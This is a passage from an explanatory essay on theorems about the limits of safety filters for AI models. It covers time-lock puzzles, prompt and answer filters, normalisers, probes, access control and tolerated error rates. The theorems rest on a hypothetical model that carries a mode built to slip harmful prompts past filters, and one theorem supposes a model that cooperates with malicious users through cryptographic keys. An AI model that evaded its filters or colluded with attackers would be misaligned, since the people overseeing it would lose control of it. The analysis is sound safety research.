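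The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that someone can set quickly but that take a chosen amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. If they exist, for any such source of innocent prompts there is a model with harmful prompts that the filter cannot tell from the innocent ones.

The table lists this theorem with three related ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark in generated text.

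| Type of filter | Further assumptions | What the filter cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts and is much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | Recognise all harmful prompts |
| Checks prompts and may be more powerful than the model | The model cooperates with malicious users through cryptographic keys | Recognise all harmful prompts |
| Checks prompts and answers, and may be more powerful than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist, and judging harm can take far longer than running the filter | Recognise all harmful answers |
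| Edits prompts before the model reads them | A watermark can survive the same edits | Remove all harmful instructions |

The result on edited prompts is relevant to normalisers, but it covers only edits that a watermark could survive. It therefore does not rule out drastic rewriting, such as reducing every request to one of five fixed questions. All four proofs concern text, but they presumably extend to pictures, because a picture file is also a string of symbols.

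Each theorem proves that some model defeats the filter, not that every model does. The model in the main proof has a mode designed to defeat filters, and Ball and colleagues admit that this may seem contrived. They reply that an outside filter should work whatever model is behind it, so one counterexample is enough. They also compare their result to a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that looked artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million.

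This reply is strong when a company or regulator has to filter a model it cannot inspect, but weaker when a developer filters its own model and has evidence about how it behaves. Quanta's headline that AI protections will always have holes overstates the theorem.

In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the later conference version, Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing as the model uses. They point out that Llama Guard 4 is much smaller than models such as GPT-5. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) similarly contrasts filters, which have to decide quickly, with models that can reason at length.

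The theorem supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that a filter with far less computing power than the model cannot provide a general guarantee, but not that a filter with equal power could. LangSec also suggests the opposite remedy, which is to limit what the model may do with an input until a simple recogniser can handle it.

Ball and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals, as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a guardrail must be as intelligent as the system it checks, so Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. One possible answer is that the guardrail only evaluates plans, which could make it easier to trust than a system that carries them out. The theorem about answers would still apply, since it holds even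 for a filter more powerful than the model.

### What the theorems leave open

None of these results sets a minimum for how often a filter fails in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues prove that very accurate guards exist for any fixed pattern of use. Suppose a finite list covers more than 99% of the outputs a model produces. A guard that passes the permitted entries on the list and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output and wrongly blocks less than 1% of outputs. The difficulty is finding out which entries are permitted.

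A low average error does not protect against someone who searches for the exceptions. Let α be the share of uses that come from attackers, σ the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ the smallest loss that follows. The expected loss per use is then at least

α × σ × λ

If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker and half of those attacks succeed, one use in 20,000 causes harm, however accurate the guard is for everyone else.

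The main theorem on prompt filters does not cover a filter with nearly as much compute as the model. It also does not cover probes, which can run on little compute because they read what the model has already computed. By inference, using little compute is not enough to bring a probe under the theorem, but the proofs do not guarantee that a probe will work.

Builders can also restrict users and actions through access control, which Glukhov and colleagues recommend. The system separates trusted from untrusted sources and limits the tools and data that untrusted content can affect. An attacker who gets past the filter may then gain little.

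For policies that depend on meaning, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate instead of promising that a system will never produce something. The policy should state which pattern of use and type of attacker the rate applies to, and who reviews the mistakes.
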